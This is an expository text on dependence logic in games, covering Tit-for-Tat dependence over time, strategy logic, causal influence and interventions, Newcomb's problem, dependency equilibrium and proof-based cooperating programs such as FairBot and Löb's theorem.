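[move_Ann]⟨move_Bob⟩ win_Bob

for "after every move by Ann, Bob has a move that makes him win". The LFD counterpart is 𝔻_∅ 𝔼_Ann win_Bob, which is true of these four rows whether or not Bob sees Ann's move. But Bob has a winning strategy only if he sees it. A logic of strategies therefore needs to specify which rows a player is able to remove, as well as which rows there are. Independence-friendly logic does this with its slashed quantifiers.

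### Dependence from one round to the next

Many strategies respond to earlier events. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who follows *Tit-for-Tat* cooperates (C) in the first round and then copies the other player's previous choice, so they defect (D) in the round after the other player defects. Baltag and van Benthem express this kind of dependence with a next-step operator. D⁽¹⁾_Ann Bob is true at a state s when Bob makes the same choice right after s as he does right after every other state in which Ann chooses as she does in s.

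Baltag, van Benthem and Li (2022), in *Dependence Logics in Temporal Settings*, replace this operator with names for future values. The term ○Bob stands for Bob's choice in the next round, so the formula becomes D_Ann ○Bob. Their models add a function to the table that maps each row to the row for the next round, so the players' current choices together determine all their next choices. If a player's strategy also depends on earlier rounds, the model needs an extra variable to store that information.

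Suppose that Bob plays Tit-for-Tat, and that Ann cooperates in the next round exactly when their current choices match.

| Current round | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC |
| CD | DC | DD |
| DC | DD | CD |
| DD | CD | DC |

Ann's current choice alone does not determine her next one, since C is followed by C in the first row and by D in the second. But her choices in two successive rounds determine her choice in the next, and we can derive this without the table.

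1. Ann's current choice fixes Bob's next choice, because he plays Tit-for-Tat.
2. Her current and next choices together therefore fix both players' choices in the next round.
3. Both players' choices in any round fix Ann's choice in the round after it. This also holds one round later, so D_{○Ann, ○Bob} ○○Ann is true.
4. By transitivity, D_{Ann, ○Ann} ○○Ann is true.

Baltag and colleagues obtain a complete set of axioms by adding two principles to LFD. The first is that all the current values together determine every next value. The second is a rule that a theorem is still a theorem after we move all its variables one step into the future. The logic is decidable because we can write each next value as a function of all the current ones, and LFD remains decidable when we add function symbols.

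D_Ann ○Bob is also true if Bob always does the opposite of what Ann just did, or always defects. To describe Tit-for-Tat itself, we need the equation ○Bob ≡ Ann, which means that Bob's next choice equals Ann's current one in *every* state. LFD stays decidable when we add global equations like this one, but not when we add ordinary equality atoms, which can be true in one state and false in another. A global equation is true everywhere or nowhere, so a procedure can go through all the ways in which the variables might be equal and, in each case, replace equal variables with a single one.

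Baltag and colleagues also add an operator for what will be true in the next round. Saying that a dependence will hold in the next round differs from saying that it holds between the players' next choices. Suppose the table has only the rows CD, DC and CC, and each leads to CC. At CD, Ann's next choice fixes Bob's next choice, because every next round is CC. But it is not true that in the next round her choice will fix his, because she plays C in both CC and CD, while Bob plays C in one and D in the other. The two kinds of statement are equivalent if we compare only states that occur at the same time. Without that restriction, the statement about the next round implies the one about next choices but not the reverse, and the logic still has a complete set of axioms and is decidable.

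In these models every state has exactly one successor, so the players they describe already follow fixed rules and have no choice left to make. The direction of a dependence may also differ from the direction of influence. If Bob plays Tit-for-Tat, he copies Ann's current choice in the next round. His next choice therefore determines her current one in the logical sense, and D_{○Bob} Ann is true, although nothing he does tomorrow affects what she does today. Baltag and colleagues make this point about recursion equations in general, and conclude that games and causality need more structure.

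### Dependence between whole strategies

*Strategy logic* describes players who still have a choice, by quantifying over strategies. A formula can state that for every strategy x there is a strategy y with which some goal is reached. In a long game, a strategy specifies a move after every possible history, so y may depend on what x would do after histories that never occur. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017) compares three rules for what y may depend on.

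- *Classic*: on the whole of every strategy quantified before y.
- *Elementary*: only on what those strategies do along the history that y is responding to.
- *Timeline*: in addition, on what all the "for every" strategies do at earlier points of that history, including strategies quantified after y.

The classic and elementary rules can give the same claim different truth values. Suppose a token can move from a start to A or B, and from either of these to 1 or 2. Consider the claim that for every strategy x there is a strategy y that goes to B and ends at the same number as x. If x goes through A, y's move at B has to match x's move at A. The classic rule allows this, so the claim is true under that rule. The elementary rule forbids it, because A is not on the way to B, so the claim is not true under that rule. Its negation is not true either, because that would require an x whose final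 number no strategy through B can match, and no such x exists. Under the elementary rule, the claim is therefore like an undetermined sentence in independence-friendly logic.

The timeline rule allows some strategies that the elementary rule does not. Suppose that Bob moves to a or b, and Ann then moves to 1 or 2. For any given strategy x of Bob's, Ann wants a strategy that reaches 1 against x but reaches 2 against some other strategy of his, x′. This is impossible under the elementary rule, because her move cannot depend on where x went, so her strategy must lead to 1 from both a and b. Under the timeline rule, her move can depend on this, so she moves to 1 from the place x went to and to 2 from the other. She then reaches 2 against any x′ that goes to the other place.

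Gardy and colleagues prefer the timeline rule because real players base their decisions on what they have observed. In this example, however, the rule allows Ann's move to depend on something she does not observe. When Bob follows x′, her move still depends on where x would have gone.

The restrictions also make formulas faster to check. Checking whether a formula of full strategy logic is true in a given game can take time that exceeds any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Gardy and colleagues identify a fragment in which, under the timeline rule, checking takes doubly exponential time and exactly one of a formula and its negation is true.

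The usual formula for Nash equilibrium is not in this fragment, which limits how a formula may combine its goals. If we swap the results for some of the goals between two acceptable patterns of goals reached and missed, at least one of the two new patterns must be acceptable. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each only win or lose. In one equilibrium, Ann wins whether or not she deviates, and Bob loses whether or not he deviates. In another, the roles are reversed. If we swap the results for not deviating, Ann wins only if she deviates in one new pattern, and Bob wins only if he deviates in the other, so neither pattern is an equilibrium.

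### One table, several explanations

Now suppose that Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and only matching choices can occur.

| Ann | Bob | Pay-offs | Nash equilibrium | Weakly Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 9, 9 | yes | yes |
| D | D | 1, 1 | yes | no |

Both rows satisfy the LPFD formula for Nash equilibrium because neither player can switch alone. The rows could have come about in at least four ways.

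- Bob sees Ann's choice and copies it.
- Ann and Bob have a binding agreement to act alike.
- Carol sends both of them the same instruction, and both obey.
- Ann and Bob are two copies of the same decision procedure in the same situation.

The formula for Nash equilibrium is true at CC in all four cases, but the players' reasons for staying there differ. If Bob copies Ann, she would lose 8 by defecting, because he would defect too. Bob could gain 1 by defecting after she has cooperated, so something has to make him copy her. If both follow Carol's instruction, either could gain 1 by disobeying, because the other would still cooperate. If they have a binding agreement, neither can defect alone.

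### Testing a formula for causal influence

Baltag and van Benthem offer an LFD formula for one common notion of causal influence. Let V be the set of all variables. Then x influences y when

D_{V−{y}} y ∧ ¬D_{V−{x, y}} y.

We can define "x influences y" to mean that all the other variables together fix y, but no longer do so if we leave out x. With only Ann and Bob, "Ann influences Bob" becomes D_Ann Bob ∧ ¬D_∅ Bob. This is true in both rows, since Ann's choice fixes Bob's and Bob's choice varies, and "Bob influences Ann" is true for the same reasons. The formula is therefore true in both directions whether Bob copies Ann, Ann copies Bob, or both follow Carol.

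Adding a column for Carol's instruction does not help if both players always obey, because the only rows are then CCC and DDD. Carol's instruction alone is enough to determine Bob's choice, so the formula implies that Ann does not influence him. But Ann's choice alone is also enough to determine Bob's, so the formula implies that Carol does not influence him either, even though her instruction is the real cause.

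It does better if Ann sometimes disobeys.

| Carol's instruction | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | C |
| C | D | C |
| D | C | D |
| D | D | D |

Ann's choice no longer fixes Bob's, so the formula correctly counts Carol, but not Ann, as an influence on Bob. But it also counts Bob as an influence on Carol, since his choice fixes her instruction and Ann's alone does not. Baltag and van Benthem intend the formula only for an *endogenous* y, a variable that the model explains through other variables. Declaring Carol's instruction exogenous removes the wrong result, but the direction of influence then comes from that declaration, not from the table. Baltag and van Benthem acknowledge that identifying the truly causal dependences requires a separate decision.

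*Interventionist* logics of causality, which build on Judea Pearl's work, include that decision in the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates whatever depends on it. We can write "Bob copies Ann" as Bob := Ann, then start from CC and compare forcing Ann to defect with forcing Bob to defect.

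| Explanation | Equations | Force Ann to defect | Force Bob to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob copies Ann | Bob := Ann | DD | CD |
| Ann copies Bob | Ann := Bob | DC | DD |
| Both obey Carol | Ann := Carol, Bob := Carol | DC | CD |

All three explanations produce the same two rows for Ann and Bob if nobody intervenes. The interventions distinguish them, but some produce rows, such as DC, that are not in the original table. Observing that Ann defects, by contrast, only deletes rows and always leaves DD. Baltag and van Benthem suggest that updates that fix a value are the LFD counterpart of interventions, but such an update gives the same result as forcing Ann's choice only if Bob copies her. Fausto Barbero and Gabriel Sandu add equations to teams so that one logic can express both observations and interventions.

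Two copies of a decision procedure are like two players who obey Carol, with the procedure as the common cause. Forcing one copy to defect does not affect the other, but changing the procedure changes both. The equations do not settle which of these interventions a player should have in mind when deciding.

### Choosing when choices match

Philosophers usually discuss this question through *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Ann can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains 1,000 dollars. A highly reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

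| Ann takes | Prediction: closed box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| closed box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

According to *evidential decision theory*, Ann should choose the action that would be the best news about her pay-off, so she should take only the closed box. According to *causal decision theory*, she should choose the action that would cause the highest pay-off. Since the contents are already settled, this means taking both boxes, which gains her an extra 1,000 dollars whatever the closed box contains.

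David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar players is two Newcomb problems, in which each player's choice serves as the prediction of the other's. Let p be the probability that Bob's choice matches Ann's, whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoff is 9p given that she cooperates and 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p, given that she defects. Under evidential theory, she should therefore cooperate when p is above 5/9. Causal theory instead uses the probability q that Bob cooperates, which Ann's choice does not affect if he is merely similar to her. Her expected payoff is then 9q if she cooperates and 10q + (1 − q), or 9q + 1, if she defects, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

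The best argument for causal decision theory comes from cases where a choice is only a symptom. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking were harmless, giving up smoking would be evidence that a person lacked the gene but would not change their genes. Evidential theorists reply that people who already feel the urge to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from the decision. They also point out that in Newcomb's problem, those who take only the closed box usually leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that by the time of the choice, the chooser can no longer affect whether the million is in the box.

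The two theories agree in some of the cases that produce the matching table. If Bob copies Ann, both recommend that she cooperate, since she then earns 9 instead of 1. If Carol's instruction causes both choices and Ann has heard it, she already knows what Bob will do, so her choice is no further evidence about his and both theories recommend defecting. They disagree when Ann and Bob are copies that cannot observe what they have in common. Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that such players should cooperate, because each can infer that the other will reach the same conclusion.

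A causal theorist has to consider what would happen if Ann defected and Bob still cooperated, but the matching table omits this case. Even if the case never occurs, the table leaves out something Ann is able to do. A table of admissible profiles is therefore not enough to apply causal decision theory.

Wolfgang Spohn (2003) bases a solution concept for games, the *dependency equilibrium*, on the evidential comparison. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over profiles in which every action a player might take maximizes that player's expected pay-off, conditional on the action. The probabilities of the other players' choices may therefore vary with the action. If an action has probability 0, Spohn approximates the distribution by distributions that give every profile a positive probability, and takes the limit of the expected pay-offs.

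Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If CC has probability 1 − ε, CD and DC have probability ε² each, and DD has the rest, then as ε shrinks towards 0, the value of cooperating approaches 9. The value of defecting approaches 1, because when Ann defects, Bob nearly always defects too. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium, because the definition allows the players' choices to be independent. Some mixtures qualify too. If all four profiles can occur and, whichever action a player takes, the other player matches it with probability 5/9, both actions are worth 5.

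In Robert Aumann's better-known *correlated equilibrium*, a player who considers a different action assumes that the probabilities of the others' choices stay the same. Defecting is then always better, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Spohn needed to explain how those probabilities could vary with a player's action when neither player's action causes the other's. He proposed that players include their own decision situations in their causal picture, and argued that this can justify both taking one box and cooperating.

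### Programs that look for proofs

Two players can also make their choices depend on each other by submitting programs that read each other's code and choose for them. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two players who both submit it are in equilibrium and cooperate. But if one of them adds a harmless comment to the code, both programs defect.

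*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and co-authors, replaces the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation therefore depends on a proof that the other cooperates.

Let p mean that Ann's FairBot cooperates and q that Bob's does. Let □φ mean that φ is provable in a fixed formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The code of the two programs makes two equivalences provable:

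p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

*Löb's theorem* states that if □φ → φ is provable, then φ is provable. We can use it to show that both programs cooperate.

1. Let r be "p and q". Since r implies both p and q, □r implies both □p and □q.
2. By the two equivalences, □p implies q, and □q implies p.
3. So □r → r is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, r is provable. Each program therefore finds its proof and cooperates.

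Without the boxes, the equivalences would mean only that p is true exactly when q is. The players could then both cooperate or both defect, which are the two rows of the matching table. Löb's theorem leaves only mutual cooperation.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three laws of provability: if φ is provable, so is □φ; if □(φ → ψ) and □φ are true, so is □ψ; and □φ implies □□φ. It also uses a sentence β that refers to its own provability, constructed by Gödel's method so that β ↔ (□β → φ) is provable.

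| Step | Provable formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □β → □(□β → φ) | β implies □β → φ, and we apply the first two laws |
| 2 | □β → (□□β → □φ) | second law |
| 3 | □β → □φ | step 2, and □β implies □□β |
| 4 | □β → φ | step 3 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 5 | β | step 4 is equivalent to β |
| 6 | □β | first law |
| 7 | φ | steps 4 and 6 |

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate, and also considers whether either player could gain by submitting a different program. If the theory proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore cannot earn 10 against FairBot, and the most it can get is 9, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. Their code need not be identical, because each searches for a proof about the other's behaviour.

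FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 10 by defecting. Barasz and co-authors therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger theory, that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so that FairBots with a large enough search limit still cooperate. A different program avoids proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. If two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends when one cooperates immediately, and every earlier program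 in the chain copies that choice. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

Dependence on a proof is not the same as the dependence D_x y. Suppose that Bob submits FairBot, and Ann chooses among four programs.

| Ann's program | Ann's move | FairBot's move |
|---|---|---|
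| FairBot | C | C |
| always cooperates | C | C |
| always defects | D | D |
| cooperates if the theory is consistent | C | D |

In the first three rows, Ann's move determines Bob's, as if he were copying her. In the fourth, if the theory is consistent, Ann's program cooperates, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory cannot prove its own consistency. FairBot therefore finds no proof that she cooperates, and defects. Its move depends on whether Ann's cooperation is provable, which her move alone does not determine.

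Once both players have submitted their programs, only one row is left, and every dependence atom is trivially true. D_Ann Bob compares rows, so it cannot explain why two FairBots cooperate, but the proof by Löb's theorem applies to that single row. The modality 𝔻_X obeys the three laws of provability listed above, and it also obeys 𝔻_X φ → φ for every φ. Provability cannot obey this last law, because if □φ → φ were provable for every φ, Löb's theorem would make every φ provable, including contradictions.
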